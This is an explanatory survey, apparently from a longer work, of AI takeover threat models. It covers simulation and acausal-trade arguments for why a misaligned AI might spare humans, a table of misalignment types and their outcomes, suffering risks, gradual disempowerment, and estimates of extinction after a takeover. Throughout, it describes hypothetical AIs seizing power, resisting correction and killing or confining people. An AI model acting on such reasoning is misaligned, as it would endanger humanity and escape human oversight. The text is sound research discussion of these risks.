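Whether people who succeed could offer an AI enough depends on how common they are. Suppose people succeed in a share *P* of branches and spend a share *y* of their resources on the deal. An AI that wins in the remaining branches gives up a share *c* of its resources to spare the humans there. If it values resources linearly and counts all branches, it gains when *P* × *y* is greater than (1 − *P*) × *c*. For *c*, the table uses the loss from a month's delay, one part in 60 billion, and Matolcsi's upper estimate for a year's delay, one part in 100 million, which allows for aliens claiming territory in the meantime.

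| Share of branches where people succeed | What they must pay if sparing people takes a month | What they must pay if it takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 part in 60 billion | 1 part in 100 million |
| One in 10 | 1 part in 7 billion | 1 part in 11 million |
| One in 1,000 | 1 part in 60 million | 1 part in 100,000 |
| One in a million | 1 part in 60,000 | 1 percent |
| One in a billion | 1.7 percent | More than they have |

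Matolcsi thinks the winners would easily agree to spend about one part in 10 million. That would be enough if sparing humans took a month and people succeeded in one branch in 6,000. If it took a year, people would have to succeed in about one branch in 11.

The winners may not know what to pay in, because the AI that killed people elsewhere might have wanted paperclips, gold obelisks or something nobody had thought of. Matolcsi answers that they could create misaligned AIs at random, see what they valued, and pay in the same proportions. If there were 100 equally likely goals, each would get a hundredth of the payments, but AIs with that goal would rule only a hundredth of the lost branches. The deal would therefore be as good for each AI as if all of them wanted paperclips.

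### The simulation argument

Matolcsi proposes a version that an AI might accept even if it had no interest in other branches. It works in five steps.

1. People succeed somewhere, build a safe superintelligence and come to control a large part of the universe.
2. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build a powerful AI. The simulations have to fool only a young AI, one just clever enough to take over the world. If software isn't convincing enough, the winners can use real planets under fake stars.
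3. When a misaligned AI takes over a simulated world, the winners watch what it does. They want it to prevent other dangerous AIs and otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It has to do this before it makes itself much cleverer or starts to test whether its world is real.
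4. If it does all this, they reveal themselves and give it ten real planets. If it doesn't, they stop it, and the most it can hope for is a computer to run on.
5. A misaligned AI that takes over the real world can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations, so it spares people in case it is.

On Matolcsi's simplest assumptions, an AI that spares people loses one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. It therefore does better to spare them if it thinks there is more than a one in 11 chance that it is in a simulation. Later, as it spread through a universe too large for anyone to bother simulating, it would become confident that its world was real, but by then it would already have made itself unable to harm the people on Earth.

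Ten planets would be far too few for an AI that wanted to expand quickly, because it could lose 17 billion stars from a month's delay. Matolcsi says the winners should find out how much each AI expects to lose and give it significantly more than that.

He would give the AI less for each person it killed during its takeover, but he doubts that losing a few planets would matter more to the AI than a better chance of winning the whole universe.

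Matolcsi also suggested demanding more from AIs with limited aims, such as staying in operation. The winners would guarantee the survival of an AI that handed power to a safe successor. An AI that only spared people would get a 50 percent chance of survival, and one that harmed people needlessly would get at most 25 percent. In the comments he accepted that this would probably fail, because anyone with enough computers could make the same AI a similar offer, including the AI itself. It could conquer the universe and then run simulations in which every copy of it survived.

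Before the post appeared, Soares had argued that nobody could fool a superintelligence with simulations. Matolcsi agrees that today's humans couldn't, but thinks a civilisation with billions of stars could fool an AI that had just won control. Soares also thinks the number of simulations is irrelevant to an AI that cares about the world outside its own experience. Suppose people survive in a billionth of branches and simulate the AI a trillion times in each. The AI might conclude that it was 1,000 times likelier to be simulated than real. But if it wanted the most paperclips across all branches, it would compare only the total it received from people with the total it gave up, as in the table above.

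Matolcsi accepts this for an AI that reasons this way, but he wants many simulations because the first AI to take over might not. A less sophisticated AI might just consider whether its world was probably real or simulated, and then the number of simulations would matter a great deal.

Soares regards the plan as a threat to any AI that cares only about its own experiences, and he expects a sensible AI to ignore threats because giving in invites more of them. Matolcsi means the plan as an offer, and he says he would let even an uncooperative AI keep running so that no AI would be worse off for having been simulated.

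### Too few survivors

Soares's main objection is that there may be almost no branches in which humans succeed and have something to trade. A 20 percent chance of success can reflect uncertainty about how hard alignment is, rather than the share of branches in which people succeed. An engineer who gives a bridge even odds of carrying a lorry may still expect it to hold in nearly every branch or collapse in nearly every branch. Alignment might likewise be too hard for a civilisation like ours in nearly every branch. If success required 75 coincidences, each with even odds, people would succeed in about one branch in 4 × 10²², and everything they had would not be enough to buy a single star for the people in the other branches.

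Matolcsi replies that the branches needn't have separated recently. Chance events affect who is born, so a world that split from ours 200 years ago could have had more careful leaders or better scientists and still be similar enough for its people to want the same insurance. Soares agrees that 50 years of different births could easily change the outcome. But he argues that people in such distant branches would have an enormous number of doomed populations to rescue and no special reason to choose ours. Matolcsi thinks only the ratio of survivors to victims matters, since going further back adds both.

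A commenter argued that Soares couldn't consistently believe the odds were so extreme. If his own work lowers the risk of a takeover by at least one in 10 billion, and a single chance event decided whether he was born, then people must succeed in at least about one branch in 10 billion. That is far more than one in 4 × 10²², but it doesn't help the proposal much, because the winners would still have to give up a sixth of everything they owned if sparing people took a month, and 100 times what they owned if it took a year.

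Soares did concede another point. He had argued that the winners couldn't tell AIs that existed somewhere from countless others that never had, and so would waste nearly all their payments. Matolcsi changed his mind while they were settling the terms of a bet, by arguing that the winners could watch planets in their own territory until a species was about to launch a misaligned AI, then make their offer to that AI. Soares thinks this turns the scheme back into a sale to aliens, because the winners could just as well appear openly and buy the doomed species. He now accepts that the share of aliens who would do so under an insurance deal isn't vanishingly small, but he still expects that any future humans got would be "weird rather than nice".

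### Whether the winners would pay

Surviving humans might prefer to use their stars for something other than this trade. Soares suspects that one large flourishing civilisation is worth more than two small ones, in which case even a fair exchange between branches would be a loss. Another participant thought that anyone who wanted more Earths could build them in their own branch, which seemed much easier than persuading an AI in another.

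Matolcsi accepts that the deal is bad for someone who wants the most total happiness and doesn't care where it is. He wants the deal because he doesn't want his friends and their children to be killed, and a copy of Earth elsewhere wouldn't save them. Not everyone would have to agree with him. If the people now alive divided the universe equally, 80 of them could provide one part in 100 million of it by giving up their shares.

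The winners might no longer want to keep their promise after a million years of safety. One commenter compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all the money he ever earns on comics, which the adult would ignore. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would keep a promise to spend one part in 100 million of his fortune on toys. The commenter doubted this too, because someone who already has every comfort may still have a use for every star. The deal could still work if the AI wasn't certain the promise would be kept. If it thought the winners had an even chance of keeping it, they could make up for that by offering twice as much.

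A misaligned AI that had taken over could make a rival offer by running simulations that reward young AIs for ignoring humans. Matolcsi expects people to offer more for Earth than such an AI would, because they want Earth in particular, while an AI with linear values has no reason to offer more for it than for any other planet. Soares's argument about gold obelisks also applies here, because a young AI may not be able to work out whom to please if thousands of civilisations want different things from it.

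### AIs that would refuse

A partly misaligned AI could be harder to trade with than a paperclip maximiser. People might gladly give ten planets to a paperclip maximiser, but not to an AI that had learned from human data to want something cruel. Matolcsi hopes for compromises. An AI that loved fox hunting, for example, might accept 30 planets of robot foxes instead of ten planets of real ones. He admits that there may be no acceptable deal with some AIs, and thinks this is more likely than most of the other ways his plan could fail. An AI whose goal involved the people on Earth, such as remaking them to suit its tastes, would also have to give up that goal to make the deal.

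Other AIs might dismiss the argument and take Earth anyway. Matolcsi guesses that an AI so impatient with abstract reasoning would struggle to take over the world, but he notes that many shrewd politicians would never give up anything because of a simulation argument. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* adds that even if acausal reasoning is correct by its own standards, agents that use it won't necessarily gather more resources than agents that don't, so competition needn't favour them.

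An AI that would give up a planet because of beings it had never seen might be easy to exploit, since people could invent other beings with larger demands. One commenter thinks such an AI would lose everything to these tricks before it could take over.

Even an AI that accepts this reasoning faces a timing problem. It would lose the most by sparing people during the takeover and just afterwards, when it might not yet be able to predict what a distant civilisation would do. Another commenter pointed out that the distant civilisation would know this, and so would have no reason to reward a decision that the reward couldn't have influenced.

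## What each degree of misalignment would lead to

Misaligned AIs could differ in their goals, in how strongly they pursue them and in whether they let people correct them. These differences don't fit on one scale, so the table orders six kinds of misalignment only roughly, from goals close to human ones to goals opposed to them. It assumes the AI could take over if it chose to. The last column compares each future with the best one people could realistically achieve, and counts extinction as the loss of everything. A dagger marks an entry that rests on argument alone.

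| Kind of misalignment | Takeover | Do people survive? | How they live | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors, and the AI accepts correction | Unlikely | Yes | They run their own affairs, at least at first† | Little if they find the errors, possibly most if they don't† |
| Broadly human values with the wrong weights | Possible if it resists correction† | Probably† | Comfortably, under rules they can't change† | Anything from a little to nearly all† |
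| Strong but distorted care for humans | Likely† | Probably, though perhaps altered or replaced† | Anything from pampered to tormented† | Nearly all, or worse than extinction† |
| Slight care | Likely if it always wants more resources† | Many do, if it is patient and has no rivals† | In a reserve, a shelter or a computer, with no control† | Nearly all, on most views† |
| Indifference | Likely if it always wants more resources† | No, unless somebody pays for them | If at all, as goods for sale† | All, unless the AI's own civilisation has worth† |
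| Goals that involve harming humans | Likely† | Only if it wants living victims† | Possibly in a state worse than death† | All, or worse than extinction† |

Only three entries have any other support, and even these extrapolate from what we know to a machine nobody has built. Developers already correct flawed systems that don't resist correction, which is some evidence for the first two entries in the top row. Physics supports the third, since the warming that would kill people under an indifferent AI doesn't depend on the AI's motives.

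The chance of a takeover doesn't rise steadily with the degree of misalignment. An AI that wants only a small pile of paperclips might never rebel, while one devoted to human happiness might seize power because it sees elections as a threat to that happiness.

### Nearly right values

An AI that accepts correction has little reason to seize power, and people could fix its faults as they noticed them. The faults most likely to last are the ones people overlook or come to like. For example, an AI adviser that slightly overrated comfort might gradually teach its users to do the same, so they would see nothing to correct.

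An AI with broadly human values but the wrong weights might resist correction, because people would be trying to make it care less about something it values. If it took over, it would probably keep people alive, since human values include a good deal of concern for human lives. Life might be pleasant, but the future could still fall far short of what was possible. The size of the shortfall would depend on the returns to each value and on other factors.

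Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that a future could lose most of its potential value even if everyone in it got what they wanted. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free and wonderfully happy, have ended war and have restored Earth's environment, and they list mistakes it could still contain. It might be far too small, if the worth of a future grows with the number of good lives in it. It might treat digital minds as property, or let them vote and outvote everyone else. It might consist of blissful beings who know nothing and love nobody, which would be close to ideal if only experience matters but nearly worthless if friendship and knowledge matter too. Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open which answers are right, but they think reasonable moral views disagree so sharply on these questions that often no choice is safe on all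 of them.

They illustrate this with a model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. With five factors, the average future has a value of about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand has about 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures reach half of that. A future that scored 1 on four factors and 0.01 on the fifth would have a value of only 0.01, even though its average score across the factors would be about 0.8.

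These numbers imply more than they seem to, because Moorhouse and MacAskill measure value by gambles. If a happy world has only 3 percent of the best future's value, then a gamble with a 4 percent chance of the best future and a 96 percent chance of extinction would be better than a guarantee of the happy world. Many people would refuse that gamble, which gives them a reason to doubt either the model or their own intuitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that their view isn't intuitively obvious, but conclude that most plausible moral theories support it.

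If they are right, people could squander the future even without a misaligned AI. The harm done by an AI with the wrong weights is therefore the difference in value between the future it makes and the one people would have made. If people would have reached 3 percent of the achievable value on average, and the AI reaches 2 percent, the average loss is one percentage point. People would also lose their chance of doing much better than average.

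### Strong but distorted care

The product model can't represent futures of negative value, in which it would have been better for nobody to exist, because multiplying numbers between zero and one never gives a result below zero. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this a major mistake, since people could easily produce such futures.

An AI that cared a great deal about people but misunderstood what was good for them might produce such a future. It would have a strong motive to take over, because it would see leaving people to run their own lives as neglect. It would try to keep alive whatever it considered to be people. An AI that wanted people to be safe might keep them sedated. One that wanted their approval might rewire their brains to make them approve of everything it did, which Greenblatt would count as killing them. One that preferred a substitute for people might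 replace them altogether.

On his website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik calls an AI that falls just short of alignment a near miss. In one example, which he admits is too simple, developers give an AI a perfect description of human values and tell it to maximise them, but an error reverses the sign. The AI minimises them instead, and fills every galaxy it can reach with torment. A more accurate description of human values would make the result worse.

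Tomasik hopes this example is unrealistic, and points out that error-correcting memory and independent checks would make it less likely. But people make mistakes like this. In 2016, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign received a fraudulent email about his account, and an aide asked the IT staff whether it was real. A staff member replied that it was "legitimate", and later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into the account as a result, whereas a meaningless reply would have done no harm.

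In Tomasik's second example, people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the brains it builds suffer from severe depression, anxiety or other illnesses. The suffering would be much less concentrated than in the first example, because the AI wouldn't be aiming for it, but there could be an astronomical number of these minds. At least 10²¹ stars are within reach, so an AI that gave only a billionth of its resources to the project could still devote a trillion stars to it. An AI that cared even a little about creating happy minds, but misunderstood happiness, could therefore cause more suffering than Earth has ever contained, while an indifferent AI would have no reason to build such minds for their own sake.

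Harm needn't rise steadily with the size of the error. Tomasik draws the risk of a near miss as a curve that peaks somewhere between no alignment research and perfect success. With no research, AIs would pursue goals like making paperclips, and near misses would hardly ever happen. If the research succeeded perfectly, there would be no misses at all. Whether more research raises or lowers the risk depends on which side of the peak we are on.

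By a rough calculation, even a tiny chance of reversal could make it harmful to try to teach an AI to oppose suffering. Suppose the future would otherwise contain a millionth of all possible suffering. Teaching an AI to oppose suffering could then prevent at most that millionth. If the attempt has more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing an AI that instead creates as much suffering as possible, it increases expected suffering. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic. He thinks the case for trying to build explicit concern about suffering into an AI is less clear than the case for people having that concern themselves.

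He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than other outcomes. An AI with nearly human values might know enough to avoid the worst kinds of agony. It might also misunderstand consciousness and create fewer conscious minds than an aligned AI would. So total suffering might not follow the curve, which describes one danger.

*Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) argues that "suffering risks", outcomes that bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale, are comparable to extinction in both severity and probability. Such outcomes could be possible without being as likely as extinction, which industrial growth could cause much more simply. But an estimate that counts only deaths would leave them out.

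### Surviving with slight care

An AI that gave human survival a very small weight might still kill many people during its takeover. If it was patient and secure afterwards, it could keep the rest alive using a tiny share of its resources. It would have no reason to give them more than its preference required. If it cared only that human bodies stayed alive, it could keep everyone unconscious in sealed containers, which would take less effort than looking after people who might try to escape or harm themselves.

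A slightly better kind of care could produce much better lives. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research imagined an AI that gains 1,000 units of value from each star it uses and would gain 10 from each star people had. Such an AI would keep people alive and plausibly happy if that took few enough resources, but it would never give them a star, because it would lose 990 units by doing so.

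People in this position might have good food, long lives and loving families, and still have suffered an existential catastrophe. Among other things, they would have lost the chance to build a much larger civilisation. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider views on which value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. On such a view, even an ideal civilisation that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because it would use only one of the galaxies within reach. A reserve on one planet would achieve a tiny fraction of that.

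Not everybody values the future like this. If there is a fairly low limit to how much good humanity can add to the universe, a happy planet might come close to reaching it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think most views of this kind still make a near-best future hard to reach for other reasons. Some, for instance, count good and bad things separately, so that a very small amount of suffering can outweigh the value of adding more happy lives. They think only a narrow group of views, with serious problems of their own, would make a near-best future easy to reach. In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse also warns against thinking of a future with a tiny fraction of the best possible value as barren, since our own world with all the pain removed might have only a tiny fraction too.

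The other loss is control. Moorhouse and MacAskill's common-sense utopia might be small, but its people could discover a mistake and correct it. People in a reserve couldn't decide how many children to have, where to live or what to study unless the AI let them. Their lives would depend on its preference not changing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back. People in a reserve could easily meet that condition if a superintelligence held all the resources outside it. So somebody who doesn't care about distant galaxies could still regard the reserve as a catastrophe, although most people would prefer it to death.

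### What an indifferent AI might create

If an indifferent AI used up what people need to live, everyone would die. The universe might also lose nearly all its value, depending on what the AI did next.

In 2018, Christiano thought sympathetic people might confuse whether an AI deserves kind treatment with whether what it wants is good. An AI could be able to suffer, and so deserve kindness, but still do nothing worthwhile with the stars. He doubted the common intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose, as if they were our children. They might be more like our corporations, and it is far from obvious that an automated PepsiCo spreading through space in pursuit of something like profit would be valuable.

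Christiano thought some unaligned AIs would make good successors, meaning that giving them the universe would be better than a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned AI and a 10 percent chance of extinction. His most promising candidate was a civilisation that had evolved inside a simulation, under conditions much like ours. Somebody who would hesitate to wipe out aliens for the sake of human expansion might also hesitate to put human expansion ahead of this civilisation. Christiano tentatively guessed that an AI flourishing on its own terms might recover 25 percent of the expected value that people would lose by failing to align it, but said more thought could move this figure to zero or to over 90 percent.

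*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* disputes the assumption that these futures would have very little value in utilitarian terms. It suggests this assumption often comes from a stereotype of unaligned AIs as paperclip maximisers, or as aliens with more or less random preferences. AIs trained on human writing may be less alien than that. Still, an AI that shares some human interests won't necessarily create anything worthwhile, just as an AI that cares about something like people won't necessarily protect them.

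An indifferent AI could also create a future worse than an empty one. Tomasik points out that such an AI would have no objection to simulating people or animals in unbearable pain if this helped with some calculation. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, so the AI might also build workers that feel pain if that were the most efficient way to direct them. The amount of suffering is very hard to estimate because nobody knows how complex a system must be to suffer.

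Christiano was mainly asking what would happen to the rest of the universe, not to the people on Earth. Even a wonderful AI civilisation might have killed everyone at the start. Such a civilisation would make the table's last entry for an indifferent AI less bleak, but wouldn't change the entry on survival.

### Goals that involve harming humans

An AI that wanted people dead would cause extinction, but one that wanted people to suffer would need to keep some alive. The small amounts of resources that could save people from an indifferent AI would not protect them here, because spending more on either goal would make matters worse.

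Greenblatt thinks both kinds of goal are unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive. It is also unclear why anyone else would pay an AI to hurt a group with no power. He guesses that such active motives add about an 8 percent chance that many people die after a takeover, and a 4 percent chance of extinction.

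Threats are an exception, because an AI could threaten to torture humans unless a powerful civilisation that cared about them gave it resources. Greenblatt thinks this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. It also complicates the hope that distant civilisations would give resources in exchange for human survival, because their willingness to do so would give others a reason to take humans hostage.

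The experiments on emergent misalignment give some reason not to dismiss hostile goals, since the models that went wrong sounded more like villains than like indifferent machines. But Greenblatt's argument is about what an AI would want after long reflection, which the experiments didn't test. Even if he is wrong, an AI's hostility might be fairly limited. He expects that a universe shaped by an AI's strange preference about humans could be somewhat worse than an empty one, but probably much less bad than one in which an AI maximised suffering.

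### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of civilisation even if every AI did roughly what its owner asked. It argues that this could happen without any sudden jump in AI abilities or any plan by the AIs. The table's top row may therefore be less safe than it looks, even though the AI there accepts correction and has no wish to seize power.

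Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. But Kulveit and colleagues think a less visible reason matters more, which is that these systems can't run without human work and thought. Wages have made up around 60 percent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending is about 70 percent. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, and people have that money largely because companies need their labour.

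Governments also depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies. When a state can fund itself from oil instead of taxes on its citizens, it tends to be less responsive to them. The same might happen in a state funded by taxes on AI companies, and if machines also did the work of its police and soldiers, there would be no human officers to refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its believers usually died out with them. If AIs could keep spreading such an ideology, it could outlive its believers.

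Competition would push companies and countries to replace people with AI. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that kept humans in charge of its defence might fall behind its rivals. Attempts to protect people in one area could weaken them in another. For example, if a government taxed AI profits and gave everybody an income, people would no longer be poor, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed their work or taxes.

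The first stages might look like success. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise as automation advances, then collapse before automation is complete. In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people stay rich but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks wealthy.

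A simple example shows how the first could lead to the second. Suppose the economy doubles every year, while the share of income that goes to people starts at 100 percent and falls by 40 percent a year. After ten years people are six times as rich, but they receive only 0.6 percent of all income. If people and machines spend the same proportion of their income on land, people will end up with 0.6 percent of the land. That is about 110 square metres each for eight billion people, which is too little to feed them by ordinary farming.

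People who already owned land could refuse to sell it, so the example also depends on whether property rights last. Kulveit and colleagues cite economists who worry that humans might become too weak to defend those rights. They also mention England's landed aristocrats, who lost power to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution despite starting with most of the wealth.

Kulveit and colleagues think this process could plausibly end in extinction if the loss of influence were global and permanent. Machines might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. The final stage would resemble the future in which machines cover farmland with solar panels, but it could come about without anyone seizing power. They don't give a probability themselves, but they quote Critch's personal estimate, made in 2024, of a 50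 percent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI in a way that led to human extinction. He put most of that probability on control passing between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

Even if each AI were aligned with its owner and did its job properly, the whole system could drift away from what people need. Small errors would add to the drift. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent AIs. If working with an assistant changed what those teams valued, and the teams won because they were more efficient, important work would increasingly reflect values that people don't hold.

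Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include only the feedback that makes things worse. He thinks they depict a society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition, which is unlike anything in history. People also respond to what they think is coming, as when a rumour that a bank will fail causes a run on it within a day. He therefore expects movements for and against AI, differences between countries, and possibly major conflict, well before people become irrelevant. The expectation of advanced AI might itself cause some of the worst disruption.

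This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose control smoothly, especially in the early stages, when workers can still strike and soldiers can still disobey. Kulveit and colleagues expect those powers to fade as machines take over the work, and a state with advanced AI might be able to stop a protest before it began. Resistance would also have to succeed in many countries at once, or the ones that gave AI more authority could overtake the rest. Conflict might not help people keep control either, since a government afraid of losing a war would have a strong reason to hand its army over to machines.

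## Estimates of how likely extinction is after a takeover

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, there would be about a 25 percent chance of human extinction, and that on average about half of the people alive at the time would die. He calls his notes for Redwood Research "pretty low-effort", but he shows most of his working, so readers can see which assumptions matter.

The estimate uses his 300-year limit on what counts as extinction and his broad definition of death, which includes forced rewiring and uploads that people wouldn't accept. In the comments, he adds that stored copies of people count as dead if nobody ever runs them.

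### Greenblatt's calculation

Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone unless the AI had some reason to keep people alive. He gives an 85 percent chance that the AI would have at least a small reason, either because it cared or because somebody else would compensate it. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small reason wouldn't be enough, for instance because the AI was impatient or racing against rivals. The chance that the AI has a reason and that the reason is enough is therefore 0.85 × 0.8, or 68 percent.

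He sees a 30 percent chance that the AI would care strongly, with a weight above one in a thousand. He thinks this cuts the failure rate from 20 to 15 percent, which raises the 68 percent to about 72. After another small adjustment because some AIs might not want to expand quickly, he estimates a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity.

He then puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15 percent, without explaining how he got from 25 to 15. The figure happens to equal the chance that the AI has no reason at all to spare people, but he doesn't draw that connection. He adds two other causes of extinction:

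| Cause | Chance of extinction, given a takeover |
|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 percent |
| An AI that wants to kill people or do something equivalent | 4 percent |
| The takeover itself, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5 percent |

If the causes are independent, the chance of escaping all three is 0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95, or about 78 percent. That leaves a 22 percent chance of extinction, so Greenblatt's 25 percent is rounded up a little. The unexplained step affects the total more than this rounding does. The total would be 32 percent if industrial expansion killed everyone whenever it killed a large share of humanity, and 13 percent if it did so in only a fifth of those cases.

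To estimate expected deaths, Greenblatt assumes that about 35 percent of people would die in the cases without extinction. Those cases make up 75 percent of the total, so they add about 26 percentage points to the expected share of people killed, on top of the 25 from extinction.

### How far the answer can move

The result depends most on the 85 percent chance that the AI has some reason to spare people. One commenter on the Redwood Research notes puts the chance of an AI caring "even a little bit" at no more than 10 to 15 percent, including caring because of trade. If so, and if such a reason still proves insufficient 20 percent of the time, the AI would have a strong enough reason to spare people only about 10 percent of the time.

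Another commenter puts the chance that trade would save people from something like death at no more than 50 percent, and the chance that kindness would do so at no more than about 25 percent. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one would save people is at most about 63 percent. The commenter's own estimates for both are much lower than these limits.

Greenblatt has also revised his view. In the comments, he gives a 35 percent chance that an AI would intrinsically care enough to spend more than one part in 10 billion of its resources on keeping humans alive. He gives a 75 percent chance that trade would provide enough incentive, provided that the AI cares about trade with distant civilisations and nobody offers more for some other outcome. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one is enough is 84 percent, almost exactly his original figure, but it drops to 35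 percent if trade is dismissed.

The next table applies Greenblatt's 20 percent failure rate to each of these views and keeps his estimates of 4 and 5 percent for the other causes. It leaves out his small adjustments, so the first row is slightly higher than his result. The fourth column assumes that 60 percent of failures end in extinction, the ratio of his 15 percent to his 25 percent.

| View | Chance of any reason to spare people | Chance that it exists and is enough | Extinction, if 60 percent of failures kill everyone | Extinction, if every failure does |
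|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's original figure | 85 percent | 68 percent | 26 percent | 38 percent |
| The second commenter's upper limits | 63 percent | 50 percent | 36 percent | 54 percent |
| Greenblatt's later figure, without trade | 35 percent | 28 percent | 48 percent | 74 percent |
| The first commenter | 12.5 percent | 10 percent | 58 percent | 91 percent |

So the same method can produce almost any estimate from Greenblatt's to one close to Yudkowsky and Soares's. People who agree about industry, war and the cost of shelters could still differ by 50 percentage points because they disagree about an AI's motives.

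Part of this disagreement is about what "slight care" means. One critic values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents, and spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than 1 percent of it on apples. Similarly, an AI could slightly prefer a world with humans in it and still choose an extra galaxy every time. Greenblatt replies that he wouldn't call this slight care. He means that the AI is willing to give up about a billionth or a trillionth of its resources, however large they turn out to be. This definition answers the objection but makes the 85 percent harder to accept, because it excludes AIs that do like people but would readily choose more resources over them.

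Greenblatt now thinks there is about a 35 percent chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, and about a 25 percent chance that it would cause something effectively like extinction. He hasn't published a new total for extinction from all three causes, but it would be about 32 percent if his estimates for the other two were unchanged.

### Other estimates that assume a takeover

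Greenblatt had given different numbers earlier, in the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*. He first put the chance that an AI would kill more than 99 percent of people at 50 percent, with a two-thirds chance that it would then kill everyone, which makes extinction about 33 percent likely. He later edited the comment to lower the 50 percent to 20, which would put extinction below 20 percent. His estimate of extinction has gone from about 33 percent to under 20, up to 25, and probably up again.

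Christiano wrote in the same discussion that the chance that an AI takeover would involve billions of deaths was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance". Two billion deaths would leave three-quarters of humanity alive, so his estimate is compatible with a much smaller chance of extinction.

One of Greenblatt's critics expects either very few deaths or nearly total extermination. The critic argues that if an AI were about to boil the oceans, people would fight back, and the AI would either lose or have to destroy them. The critic also argues that hospitals, armies and power grids tend to limit the damage until they collapse, after which deaths rise sharply. The critic compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

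The airliner comparison is weaker than it looks, because everyone on an airliner is in the same crash, while people are spread across a planet and an AI might treat some differently from others. But the argument about resistance still challenges Greenblatt's view that many takeovers would kill a large minority of people and no more.

The critic's overall forecast, which doesn't assume a takeover, has three parts:

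- a 29 percent chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny number survive in something like a zoo
- an 8 percent chance that superintelligence kills between 1 and 99 percent of people
- a 63 percent chance that it kills fewer than 1 percent

The critic says this works out at about 89 percent expected deaths given a takeover. That is right if a takeover happens in exactly the 37 percent of cases covered by the first two parts and the second part kills half of humanity on average, which makes expected deaths 33 points out of 37. But this calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If 13 of the remaining 63 points were such takeovers, expected deaths given a takeover would fall to 66 percent.

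Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that humans would go extinct if somebody built a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Their estimate doesn't assume a takeover, so they have to be nearly sure of the takeover as well as the extinction. If a takeover were 90 percent likely and Greenblatt's estimate of a 25 percent chance of extinction after a takeover were right, the overall chance of extinction would be about 23 percent.

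Soares is less absolute in discussion than the book's title suggests. He says he isn't arguing with high confidence against humanity getting a small future in an alien zoo or on an asteroid turned into a computer. But every plausible future he sees for humanity first passes through something he would squarely call death. Other people might therefore say that some of those he counts as dead had survived.

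### Estimates that include the chance of a takeover

Greenblatt added the words "conditional on AI takeover" to his conclusion after a reader asked him to, because people who skimmed it might come away with the wrong number. The estimates that researchers gave the press in September 2026 are easy to misread in the same way. Most of them are estimates of the chance that a takeover happens and then leads to extinction, not the chance of extinction once a takeover has happened.

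*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates of the chance of extinction. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, put it at more than 10 percent within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

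If extinction could come only through a takeover, and a takeover led to extinction 25 percent of the time, as Greenblatt estimates, then Hubinger's 10 percent would require at least a 40 percent chance of a takeover within the decade. Irving's 50 percent would be impossible, because even if a takeover were certain, the chance of extinction would be only 25 percent. Irving must expect takeovers to be deadlier than Greenblatt does, or expect AI to cause extinction in other ways.

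Multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps can produce a much lower estimate. One reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a 90 percent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training then fails to align it, a 30 percent chance that better methods also fail, a 40 percent chance that no early disaster leads people to shut it down, and an 80 percent chance that it can defeat humanity. Together, these give a 2.6 percent chance that humanity is either killed or disempowered.

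Press reports have sometimes changed the estimates. The summary of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the danger period as "this decade", but the article quotes Hubinger as saying "within the next decade", which could be several years longer. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Loss of control is different from extinction, and Christiano has long treated them as separate questions.

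### What surveys have asked

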